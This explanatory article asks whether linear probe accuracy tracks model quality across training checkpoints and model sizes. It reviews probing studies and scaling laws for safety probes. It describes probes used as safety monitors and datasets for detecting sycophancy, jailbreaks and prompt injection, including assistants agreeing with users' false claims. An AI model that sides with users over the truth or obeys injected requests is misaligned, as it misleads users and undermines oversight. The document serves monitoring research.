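# Does probe accuracy track model quality across training checkpoints and model sizes?

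## What is a probe, and what would it mean for it to track model quality?

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger neural network. It shows how easily a simple predictor can recover some property of the input from those activations, such as a word's part of speech, the object in a photograph, or whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. The larger network does not change while the probe is trained. Because probes take little compute to train, many researchers use their accuracy to measure how useful a network's activations are, and some use it to rank whole networks. That practice assumes that probe accuracy goes up when the network gets better. Before testing this assumption with experiments, we need to define "better" and "goes up".

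### Layers, checkpoints and model size

A neural network turns its input into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and passes them through a series of processing steps called layers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a new vector for every token. Image models do much the same with small patches of a picture. The vector a model computes for an input at a given layer is called that layer's representation of the input.

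Each layer's computation depends on the model's weights, also called parameters, and the number of parameters is the model size. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. During pretraining, the long first phase, a typical language model predicts the next token of a text, and each step adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Some developers publish their checkpoints, which allowed Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, to follow probes through the training of two families of open language models, Pythia (160 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (1 to 13 billion).

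A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs slightly from a finished model with a smaller training budget. Developers normally shrink the corrections towards the end of a run, and a midway checkpoint has not had that final phase. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints saved after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run scored consistently below models that had completed runs of 20 or 40 billion tokens.

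### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's representations separate true statements from false ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) introduces a dataset for this purpose, made of pairs of short factual claims, one true and one false. In one pair, the true claim is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false claim replaces the Army with the Marine Corps. Given such data, the procedure has four steps.

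1. Freeze the model, so that nothing the probe learns can alter the model's weights.
2. Run each labelled statement through the model and record the representation at a chosen layer. A statement has many tokens, so the researcher also has to choose among them. Wu and Wei's simpler probe uses the last token only.
3. Fit a classifier, usually a logistic regression, that predicts the label from the recorded vector.
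4. Score the classifier on held-out statements, which played no part in the fitting.

The recording in step 2 only needs to be done once per model. When Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio probed an image network called ResNet-50, they could run about 100 images a second through the network but read saved recordings for 6,000 images a second from disk.

For a yes-or-no label, a linear probe computes

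p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the representation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the probability that the probe assigns to "yes". Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimize the cross-entropy between p and the true labels, a penalty that rises steeply as mistakes become more confident. With more than two classes, w becomes a matrix and softmax replaces σ. The fitting problem is convex in both cases, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

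In a toy example, the representation h has two entries, and the fitted probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A statement with h = (1.0, 0.5) scores 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the probe labels it true. A statement with h = (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1.0, and σ(−1.0) is 0.27, so the probe labels it false. A real probe differs mainly in having more weights. Wu and Wei's last-token probe on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open language model, has 3,584.

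### Accuracy, AUROC and probe error

Suppose the held-out set has six statements. The three true ones score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With the cut-off at 0.5, the probe gets four of the six right, or 67%. With the cut-off at 0.35, it gets five right, or 83%. Accuracy therefore depends on where the cut-off is set, even when the representations stay the same.

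AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The six statements form nine true–false pairs, and the true statement scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Wu and Wei report probe error, defined as 1 minus AUROC, which here is 0.11. They do so because AUROC cannot exceed 1, which can make steady improvement look like it is levelling off near the top. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99, for example, looks small but halves the probe error. Other researchers use "error" to mean 1 minus accuracy, which is a different quantity.

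### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can only take weighted sums of a vector's entries, while a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also combine them into new features. This difference affects what a good score means. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, pointed out that a layer can never hold more information about the input than the layer before it. Yet when they fitted linear probes to ResNet-50 to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed. The network had rearranged the information already in the image into a form that a linear classifier can use.

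A linear probe measures how accessible a property is, and its accuracy can rise during training even if the amount of information does not. Researchers disagree about whether accessibility is the right target. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, describes both positions. Some researchers prefer simple probes, because a complex one may work out features that the network itself never uses. Others argue that only the most complex probe gives a fair estimate of how much information is present. Comparisons between checkpoints or sizes therefore need to use the same type of probe throughout.

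### Fixed and refitted probes

Researchers can train a probe on one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others (a fixed probe), or train it again on each checkpoint (a refitted probe). The results can differ greatly, because training may move information to other directions in the vector without destroying it. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), fixed probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and undoing a rotation of the representations recovered about half of the drift. But in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a fixed probe trained at step 200,000 to forecast the model's task performance still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint.

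A falling score from a fixed probe is thus weak evidence that a model has become worse at anything. Measuring how much a simple classifier can extract from each checkpoint requires refitting the probe at each one.

### Origins and present uses

The first studies of this kind, from 2015, trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A year later, Alain and Bengio applied the method to the layers of image networks and called the classifiers probes. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure, and they probed one network at four points during its training. In his survey, Belinkov cautions that researchers have taken good probe accuracy as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these words. He adds that an accuracy figure means little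 without a comparison, such as the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network.

Two groups have a practical stake in whether probe accuracy tracks model quality. One is the developers of image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a representation for other programs to use. An encoder's output can't be marked right or wrong, so developers train a linear probe on it and measure the probe's accuracy. *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020) reports that this had become the main measure in most work on encoders that learn without labels. It is still in use. *CanViT* (2026) trained linear probes for five sizes of the encoder DINOv3, which had come with a ready-made classifier only at its largest size.

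The other group is safety teams at AI companies, who use probes as monitors. A monitoring probe scores each token for signs of misuse while the model is running, using activations the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to such probes in the company's public chatbot. The best probes came close to a prompted language model at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Each new model needs a new probe, and safety teams would like to know beforehand whether a larger model will give a better one (Wu and Wei fitted a scaling law to predict this). AUROC is only a partial guide here because it averages over all possible cut-offs, while a deployed monitor uses one. That cut-off must produce very few false alarms, because blocking too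 many conversations makes a service unusable (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026).

### Three measures of model quality

Model quality has to come from some measure other than the probe, and researchers mostly use one of three.

Held-out loss is the average penalty for the model's predictions on text it did not train on; lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. A benchmark score is the share of correct answers on a fixed set of test questions. To measure accuracy after fine-tuning, researchers train the model further on a labelled task and then test it on that task. Fine-tuning resembles linear probing, except that it changes the model as well as the added classifier (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*).

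These measures can move in opposite directions, even within a single training run. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with one billion parameters. The model kept improving on benchmarks between 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, but after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one, by up to 3% on a test of instruction-following. In smaller controlled experiments, they found that the same amount of change to a model's weights does more damage after longer pretraining. If a probe's accuracy rose between the two OLMo-1B checkpoints, it would rise with the model's benchmark scores while its performance after fine-tuning fell.

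Probe accuracy can also fail to predict fine-tuning accuracy. *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020) found a roughly linear relation between the two across variants of one family of image networks. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), which trained encoders to fill in missing parts of pictures, found them "largely uncorrelated". Ranking encoders by probe accuracy may therefore predict their fine-tuning ranking when they are closely related, but not when they were trained in different ways.

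### Four things that "tracks" can mean

The statement that probe accuracy tracks model quality covers four separate claims:

- Accuracy rises from earlier to later checkpoints within one training run.
- Accuracy rises from smaller to larger models.
- Accuracy differs between models at matched loss, that is, between models with the same held-out pretraining loss.
- Accuracy goes on rising during a plateau, a stretch of training or a range of sizes over which some other measure hardly changes.

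A rise in probe accuracy within a training run is the easiest evidence to find that accuracy tracks model quality, but it is also the weakest, because loss falls for most of a run and so correlates with anything else that moves steadily in one direction. A rise with model size has a similar weakness. It may also come from the probe itself, since larger models usually have longer representation vectors, which give the probe more weights to fit.

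Comparisons between models with the same loss are harder to arrange but more informative. If two models predict text equally well but a probe is more accurate on one of them, probe accuracy must carry information that the loss does not. Judging whether the difference matters then requires a third measure, such as accuracy after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues looked for such differences using artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. The claim about plateaus requires the same kind of comparison within a single training run or across a series of model sizes, and its strength depends on which measure has plateaued.

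### Three kinds of plateau

When the loss plateaus, the model's predictions have stopped improving on average. They may already be about as good as the data allow, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, or the plateau may be only a pause. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small language-model-style networks on algorithmic tasks and saw long plateaus followed by sudden improvement. During the plateau, the network's use of earlier tokens was already improving. Rising probe accuracy during such a pause could be an early sign that the loss will drop. At the end of training, it would have to reflect something the loss does not capture.

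Models can also reach a benchmark's ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level observed. Of the 60 language benchmarks it examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation on its index. The ceiling is often below 100% because some answer keys are wrong.

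A benchmark can also be stuck at chance. On MMLU, a widely used set of four-option exam questions, a model that guesses scores 25%. Early checkpoints of *EngGPT2* (2026), a language model with 16 billion parameters, scored about that, and the score reached roughly 55% by the end of the third phase of pretraining, while perplexity fell throughout. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), MMLU accuracy stayed near 25% until the pretraining loss dropped below about 2.2, then began to climb. *Olmo 3* (2025) gets around the problem in small models by measuring bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A four-byte answer with a probability of 1/16 scores one bit per byte. This number can improve long before the model ranks the correct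 answer first.

When benchmark scores are stuck at the bottom or top of their range, the loss is often still falling. Developers can then learn something from a probe's rising accuracy that they can't learn from the benchmark, but they could possibly have learned it from the loss.

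## Does probe accuracy rise as a model trains?

Probe accuracy usually rises early in training, and how long it keeps rising depends on the property being probed. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear case of a lasting rise in Image GPT, a family of image models trained at OpenAI. These models take a shrunken picture as a row of pixels and predict each pixel from those before it, much as a language model predicts the next token. As their predictions improved, probes got better at recognizing what a picture shows, which was not guaranteed because the models were trained without labels.

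In one study, linear probes trained at five checkpoints, from 65,000 steps to one million, became more accurate as the model's held-out loss fell. This was true at several model sizes, and at the same loss, larger models had more accurate probes. At the end of training, the best layer's probe classified ImageNet photographs with 41.9% accuracy in the model with 76 million parameters, 54.5% in the one with 455 million, and 60.3% in the one with 1.4 billion. Some of the gain from model size may come from the larger models' longer representations, which grow from 512 entries to 1,536.

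The choice of layer matters because the most useful representations were near the middle of the network. On CIFAR-10, a smaller set of labelled pictures, using the final layer of the largest of these models rather than its best layer lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

The link between loss and probe accuracy held within each run, but probe accuracy was a poor guide to which training task was better. When Chen and colleagues trained the 1.4-billion-parameter network to fill in hidden pixels instead, its ImageNet probe accuracy was 6 points lower. After fine-tuning, the hidden-pixel version scored 66.5% and the original 66.3%.

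### Grammar comes early

For language models, the broadest study is *Probing Across Time*, in which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that learns by filling in hidden words. They saved about 62 checkpoints over one million steps and ran five sets of tests on each. Only one set trains a classifier and so counts as probing in the strict sense. The other four use the model's own predictions, such as which word it puts in a gap.

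| Test set | What it tests | Trains a classifier? | When scores reach 97% of their best |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKT | Labelling words by part of speech, grammatical role or type of name | Yes, a linear one | 20% of training |
| BLiMP | Preferring a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one | No | 36% of training |
| LAMA | Filling in missing facts | No | Mostly after half of training |
| CAT | Preferring sentences that fit common sense | No | Mostly after half of training |
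| oLMpics | Simple reasoning, such as comparing sizes | No | Many tests show little or no learning |

The reasoning scores were erratic. The model stayed at chance on size comparisons, and its score on a test of "always" and "never" was highest before any training. Its score on an antonym test rose, fell and rose again.

The type of test doesn't seem to explain why models learn grammar faster than facts. Neither the factual tests nor BLiMP, a grammar test, trains a classifier, yet BLiMP scores levelled off well before factual scores. The order also stayed the same when the researchers trained RoBERTa on encyclopedia articles, news or stories alone. However, they note that an earlier study of ALBERT, a similar model, found no general improvement in linguistic or factual knowledge as pretraining went on. They attribute the difference to their own wider choice of tests.

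In a pilot run, Liu, Wang and colleagues saw the loss also begin to flatten early, at about 50,000 steps, or 5% of training. Most of the improvement in the trained probes and the loss therefore came in the same early part of the run, while the factual scores kept improving long afterward.

The type of probe also affected whether a trend was visible. In another pilot, nonlinear probes scored far higher than linear ones even on an untrained RoBERTa, and on some tasks they came close to their best scores. This left their accuracy little room to rise, so it could not show what the model was learning.

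### Meaning and names come later

*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021) found a similar order in a RoBERTa model trained on a much smaller text collection. Probes for parts of speech and sentence structure reached their best scores after 30 to 60 passes through the data, while probes for named entities (people, places, organizations) and semantic roles (who did what to whom) kept improving.

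The same researchers also compared probe scores with loss without relying on training time. They removed varying shares of a model's weights, retrained the rest, and probed each result. Across most combinations of model and task, versions with higher loss had lower probe scores. The drop was small for parts of speech and steep for phrase structure. This is better evidence of a link than probe accuracy and model quality both rising during training. The link did not hold among low-loss versions of one model, a translation encoder called CoVe.

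Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, looked at the start of training in finer detail. Using public checkpoints of BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, they found that many probes were already close to their final scores at the earliest checkpoint, step 20,000 of two million. They therefore trained their own early checkpoints, for a total of 290 models across five random starting points, and probed each for nine properties. They scored the probes by F1, which balances missed labels against wrong ones.

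The steepest gains came between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5% of training. After that, the properties separated:

- Parts of speech and topic passed 90% of their final score by about step 10,000.
- Grammatical dependencies and coreference (which words refer to the same thing) levelled off at around step 100,000.
- Named entities were still improving after step 100,000.
- Sentiment and inference between sentences had a second, smaller rise after step 100,000.
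- Question answering stayed near chance, because a linear probe could not solve the task.

Averages over a whole task hid some late learning. Among parts of speech, the score for nouns kept rising after the scores for other classes had stopped. Among named entities, scores for people and organizations kept rising while those for times and numbers did not. The late gains were in open classes, where new members can always appear in the training data.

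Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the representations. It includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so it is short when a simple probe predicts the labels well. Codelength for parts of speech kept shrinking after F1 levelled off, which means the information was still becoming easier to extract. F1 was also misleading at the start of training, because probes on the untrained model already scored above 60% for parts of speech and coreference, probably by memorizing each word's fixed random vector.

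These models all learn by filling in gaps. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar analysis of models that predict the next token, with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten training runs per size. Probe scores began to improve around step 1,000, climbed quickly until step 10,000 and then mostly held steady, except in the smaller models. Accuracy on two benchmarks of science questions followed a similar curve, and it also fell after step 10,000 in every size except the largest.

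BERT and these models match in step numbers partly by coincidence. Ten thousand steps covered about 133 million tokens in the BERT runs and about 21 billion in PolyPythias, over 150 times as many. Percentages of training also depend on the length of the run. A property that settles after 20% of one run would settle after 10% of a run twice as long. The order in which properties settle is more informative than the step or percentage.

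### Truthfulness, toxicity and other safety properties

Safety teams need probes for properties more abstract than grammar. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) probed five such properties at 360 checkpoints of Amber, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The five datasets contrast true with false answers, toxic with harmless statements, stereotyped with fair sentences, proper with improper handling of private information, and clean text with text containing typos. For each dataset, they fitted a linear probe to the last token at each of 32 layers of every checkpoint, which makes 11,520 probes per dataset.

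Probe accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated. It was highest in the middle layers. The early rise suggests that a model can separate true from false statements long before training ends, but because accuracy fluctuated afterward, these probes could not rank the later checkpoints.

Amber's benchmark scores did not move together either. *The Fine Line*, a 2024 paper, reports that between 8 and 88 billion training tokens, Amber's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, rose from 38% to 60%, with the largest gains early on. Its accuracy on MMLU stayed near chance, between 24% and 28%. A probe whose accuracy rose during this period would have tracked HellaSwag but not MMLU.

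Qian and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between representations and labels, which measures how strongly the two depend on each other, and found that it rose throughout. They used extra checkpoints from a restarted run, on the text used for Amber's first checkpoint, so the mutual information and probe accuracy curves may not cover the same part of training. The rise fits the codelength finding in BERT, where a finer measure kept changing after the probe score had levelled off.

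### Comparing probes with what the model does

Loss and benchmark scores are broad measures. Some researchers have instead compared a probe for one skill with the model's behaviour on that skill.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a DeepMind system that learns chess by playing against itself. They used linear probes to predict human chess concepts from the activations at each of the network's 20 main layers, at many points during one million training steps. Some concepts, such as king safety and mobility, came from the scoring rules of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. The researchers defined another 116 themselves, including forks and pins.

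The test positions came from a fixed set of human games, so any change in accuracy had to come from the network. The controls were probes trained on the raw board and probes trained on random target values. Many concepts became easier to predict at about the same early point in training, which was also when the network's choice of moves changed fastest. A second training run gave very similar results. The shared timing does not show that the network used those concepts to choose its moves.

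In a related experiment on the board game Hex, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) ran probes alongside tests of whether AlphaZero could use a concept to win. AlphaZero improved on those tests about halfway through training. For one concept, a connection between pieces called a bridge, the network learned related information before it could act on it, about 60% of the way through training.

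In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a language model with 350 million parameters to write short programs that steer a robot around a grid, a task where success can be measured exactly. They showed the model the grids from before and after each program ran, but never the robot's position in between. After each instruction the model wrote, they used probes to try to recover the robot's position, its direction, and whether it faced an obstacle.

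Training went through three phases:

1. In the first half, the model wrote repetitive programs, and about 10% were correct.
2. From 50% to 75% of training, the programs became more varied, and the share of correct ones rose to 25%.
3. In the last quarter, that share rose to over 90%.

In the second half of training, probe accuracy and the share of correct programs rose together. For the linear probe, a straight-line fit between the two explained 90% of the variation, but it used only about ten checkpoints, from a period when both were mostly increasing.

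Probe accuracy was misleading in the first half of training because it was noisy and often high even though the model could hardly do the task. About 20% of the way through, the model answered every request with the same instruction repeated nine times, and the effect on the robot was easy to predict. The probe was tested on the model's own output, so the test became harder as the model improved. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fixed set of positions.

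Jin and Rinard addressed this problem by changing what the instructions meant. In one version, they swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right", recomputed where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes to predict those positions from the original representations. If the model stored only a list of instructions and the probe worked out the consequences, both sets of probes should do equally well. They did early in training, but by the end the linear probe scored 63.2% with the true meanings and 57.3% with the swapped ones. That gap grew with the share of correct programs, so it tracked the model's skill without being misleadingly high at the start.

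### One reason some properties appear late

Some properties become accessible later in training than others. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tests one explanation for facts, which is that a model represents a fact in a simple linear form once it has seen the fact's terms together often enough.

They looked at relations such as "plays the instrument", which links Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar. Given the words "Miles Davis plays the", a language model turns its representation of the subject, s, into a final representation, F(s), from which it predicts "trumpet". That computation passes through many nonlinear layers. The question is whether one linear formula can stand in for it across the whole relation:

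F(s) ≈ W·s + b

The researchers estimate W by measuring how F(s) responds to small changes in s and averaging the result over eight examples. They set the offset b to the average of F(s) − W·s. They then scale W up by a factor chosen for each relation, because the estimate is too small.

As a toy example, let s be a single number. Suppose Miles Davis has s = 1 and F(s) = 5, and the slope of F there is 2. Then b is 5 − 2 × 1 = 3. For Cat Stevens, with s = 1.5, the formula predicts 2 × 1.5 + 3 = 6. If the model computes something close to 6, the same formula works for both musicians.

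Like a linear probe, this method tests whether information has a simple linear form, but it takes W from the model's own computation instead of fitting it to labels. The researchers scored each formula by causality, the share of cases in which using it to edit the subject's representation switched the model's answer, such as from trumpet to guitar.

They then counted how often the two terms of each fact appeared in the same training sequence. They could do this for eight checkpoints of OLMo, whose training data is public, between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. Causality correlated strongly with the logarithm of that count (r = 0.82), and less strongly with the count for the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

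Average causality passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 2,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, about 4,400 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, and about 1,100 times for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to be sure.

In the OLMo models, whether a relation had a good linear formula depended on how often its pairs had appeared together in the training data, not on the stage of training. If a relation's pairs appeared together 2,000 times in the first 41 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model would probably have a good linear formula for it by then. A relation whose pairs are 20 times rarer would reach the same count at 820 billion tokens, and one 100 times rarer would not reach it within 2 trillion. An average over many relations would therefore rise slowly even if each relation's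 formula formed quite quickly.

The same account could explain why probe accuracy on people and organizations improved late in BERT's training while accuracy on common word classes settled early, although Merullo and colleagues tested only facts. Their evidence is also correlational because they did not retrain a model with some facts made rarer or more common.

Linear structure mostly correlated with correct answers. In some relations it came first. For matching foods to countries, causality had reached 65% when the model answered only 42% of questions correctly. Such gaps closed with training, and in the final model the two measures differed by 11% on average. The clearest exception was naming the constellation a star belongs to. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo got 84% of these right with causality of only 44%, so a model can evidently answer correctly even when a linear method has trouble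 finding what it learned. The star and constellation pairs had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

### How closely probes follow quality, by property

Probe accuracy can also be compared with accuracy after fine-tuning. Liu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 14 of their RoBERTa checkpoints on eight benchmarks. The score for judging whether sentences are grammatical reached 97% of its best value after 16% of pretraining, and the score for sentiment did so after 32%. Both are close to the timing of the grammar tests. Scores for resolving ambiguous pronouns, which takes common sense, kept improving for longer than those on any of the five test sets in the table. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from five points in training and saw most of the gains between steps 1,000 and 20,000, though fine-tuned accuracy on grammatical dependencies kept improving up to the last step.

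For grammar, probe accuracy tracks model quality only early in training. A part-of-speech probe can distinguish a barely trained model from a partly trained one, but it is of little use for comparing checkpoints from the remaining 90% or more of a long run. Probes for named entities and semantic roles stay informative for longer, and linear structure for rare facts can keep forming late in training. In Amber, the accuracy of the truthfulness and toxicity probes rose early, then fluctuated too much to rank checkpoints. Image GPT's probe accuracy tracked the loss up to the last checkpoint. The accuracy of the robot-program probes tracked the share of correct programs in the second half of training, but before that it was more closely related to how repetitive the programs were.

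## Do larger language models give more accurate probes?

Within a family of language models, larger models usually give more accurate probes, but the size of the gain depends on the property, the type of probe and the number of labelled examples. The most thorough evidence comes from Wu and Wei, who trained probes for six safety tasks on 20 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions. The models come from five families and have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. For each model and task, they trained probes on ten different numbers of labelled examples, from 32 to one million, and scored them on 36,000 held-out examples.

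They compared two types of probe. The last-token probe reads one layer at the final token of the prompt. The CC++ probe, named after a monitoring system, reads every layer at every token, smooths the scores along the text, and uses the highest smoothed score as the text's score. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a CC++ probe has 100,352 weights, almost thirty times as many as a last-token probe.

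### Why public datasets hide the trend

Wu and Wei first probed 26 public safety datasets and found that many were too easy. On 14 of them, they could also test a bag-of-words classifier, which uses no language model and ignores word order. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. With only 32 labels, CC++ probes on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 0.90 or more on seven of these 14 datasets. When the words alone are nearly enough to classify a text, a better model can add little, so a comparison of model sizes can show little difference even if larger models represent the property better.

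They therefore built six new datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the text that determines the label.

| Task | What the two examples share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The start of a factual statement | The answer, which is true in one example and false in the other |
| Sycophancy (siding with a user over the truth) | A chat in which the user makes a claim and the assistant agrees | Whether the claim is true |
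| Policy violation | A piece of content | The policy clause it may violate |
| General harm | Part of the wording of a request | The words that make it harmful, such as "twenty pound" instead of "stage money" before "notes" |
| Jailbreak | Text meant to push a model into complying | The request inside it |
| Prompt injection | An email, web page or other data that an AI agent reads | The request hidden inside it |

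The six tasks are not fully independent. The sycophancy pairs reuse facts from the truth dataset, and the jailbreak and prompt-injection pairs reuse requests from the general-harm dataset. The wording also still contains a few clues to the label. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the general-harm pairs and repeatedly used "never" in the harmful request but not in the harmless one. After corrections, out of about 520,000 pairs, 7,377 more had "never" only in the harmful request than had it only in the harmless one.

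### Error falls steadily with size

With one million labels, the error of the CC++ probe on the truth task fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. (Probe error here is 1 minus AUROC.) Wu and Wei found that a power law fits the seven models closely:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

E(N) is the probe error with plenty of labels, and N is the number of parameters in billions. A is the error predicted for a model with one billion parameters, and α sets how steeply the error falls as models grow. For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Doubling the model size therefore cuts the error by about 14%, since 2^(−0.22) ≈ 0.86.

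The same steady improvement seems to level off when measured in AUROC. Doubling a model from one to two billion parameters lowers the predicted error from 0.150 to 0.129, so AUROC rises by 0.021. Doubling from 32 to 64 billion lowers the error by the same proportion, from 0.070 to 0.060, but AUROC rises by only 0.010.

Probe error fell as model size increased for every combination of the six tasks, five model families and two probe types. For CC++, the slope α ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, so doubling model size cut error by between 3% and 35%. The trends were flattest on the policy-violation task, whose labels combine human votes with language model outputs and are probably noisier than those of the other tasks.

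The slope α also depends on the probe. For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, α was 0.28 with the last-token probe and 0.22 with CC++. With one million labels, CC++ beat the last-token probe by 0.08 AUROC on the smallest model but by less than 0.005 on the two largest. A simple probe therefore overstates the benefit of size, because it misses more of what a small model represents than of what a large one does.

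### The benefit of size depends on the number of labels

With few labels, every probe performs close to chance. As labels are added, the error falls towards the floor E(N), and it falls sooner on larger models. Wu and Wei describe this with a second law:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of labels, and B is a constant that the researchers fit once per model family and task. For Qwen2.5 on the truth task with CC++, B is about 3,400. The term 0.5 − E(N) is the gap between chance error and the floor, and the fraction after it is the share of that gap that remains. The fraction is 1 with no labels, which gives an error of 0.5, and it approaches 0 as the number of labels grows, so the error approaches E(N).

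Take the 7-billion-parameter model with 1,000 labels. Its floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22), or 0.098. The square root of 7 is about 2.65, so the fraction is 3,400 / (3,400 + 2,650), or 0.56. The predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.56, or about 0.32. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Labels | Error, 7 billion parameters | Error, 72 billion parameters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
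| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

With 32 training labels, model size hardly seems to matter. With 1,000 labels, the larger model appears to have a big advantage, and with a million labels, a modest one. The models are the same in all three rows, so studies of probes and model size are hard to compare unless they use similar numbers of labels.

These predictions come from an approximate formula. Across the 70 measurements on Qwen2.5, it was off by 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at worst. It is particularly rough for the smallest and largest models. When the researchers fitted each model separately, the smallest needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its floor, compared with about 4,800 under the formula, and the largest needed 240, compared with about 400.

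Because size enters the second law as a square root, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance to its own error floor. Wu and Wei used this to predict whether adding labels or using a larger model would reach a target error with the smaller product of parameters and labels. In 45 cases where one option had a clearly smaller product, predictions from the laws were right 73% of the time. A simpler rule, moving to the larger model once the current model's error stops falling, was right 58% of the time. The product leaves out the money paid to people for labels, which could change which option is better.

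### Predicting the next size up

Wu and Wei fitted the laws to the three or more smallest models of a family and used them to predict the error on the next larger model. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%.

Those figures overstate how well the law predicts, because many of the errors are below 0.1 and neighbouring sizes often differ little. A fairer test compares the law with the assumption that the next model will have the same error as the largest one measured so far. The law's predictions were within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the no-change assumption.

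The law's advantage over assuming no change was greater when the gap in model size was larger. When fitted to the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, it came within 0.02 of the measured error in 68% of predictions for the 32 and 72 billion parameter models, compared with 23% for the no-change assumption. The laws also fitted the share of positive cases that a probe misses when its false-alarm rate is held at 1% or 0.1%, which is more relevant to a deployed monitor than AUROC.

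Two neighbouring model sizes are not enough to establish a trend. The Qwen2.5 series has six neighbouring pairs, and fitting the law to each pair gave values of α from −0.08 to 0.57. In one pair, the larger model had the less accurate probe. With any three neighbouring sizes, α was positive, and it stabilised once the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest.

### Families differ as much as sizes

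Probe error depends on more than model size. The table shows the fitted results for CC++ on the truth task with one million labels. The last column compares the families at the same size, using values calculated from each family's fitted law.

| Family | Models | Parameters (billions) | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Fitted error at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.8–9 | 0.76 | 0.057 |
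| Gemma-4 | 4 | about 5–31 | 0.79 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.5–72 | 0.86 | 0.094 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 7–32 | 0.89 | 0.106 |
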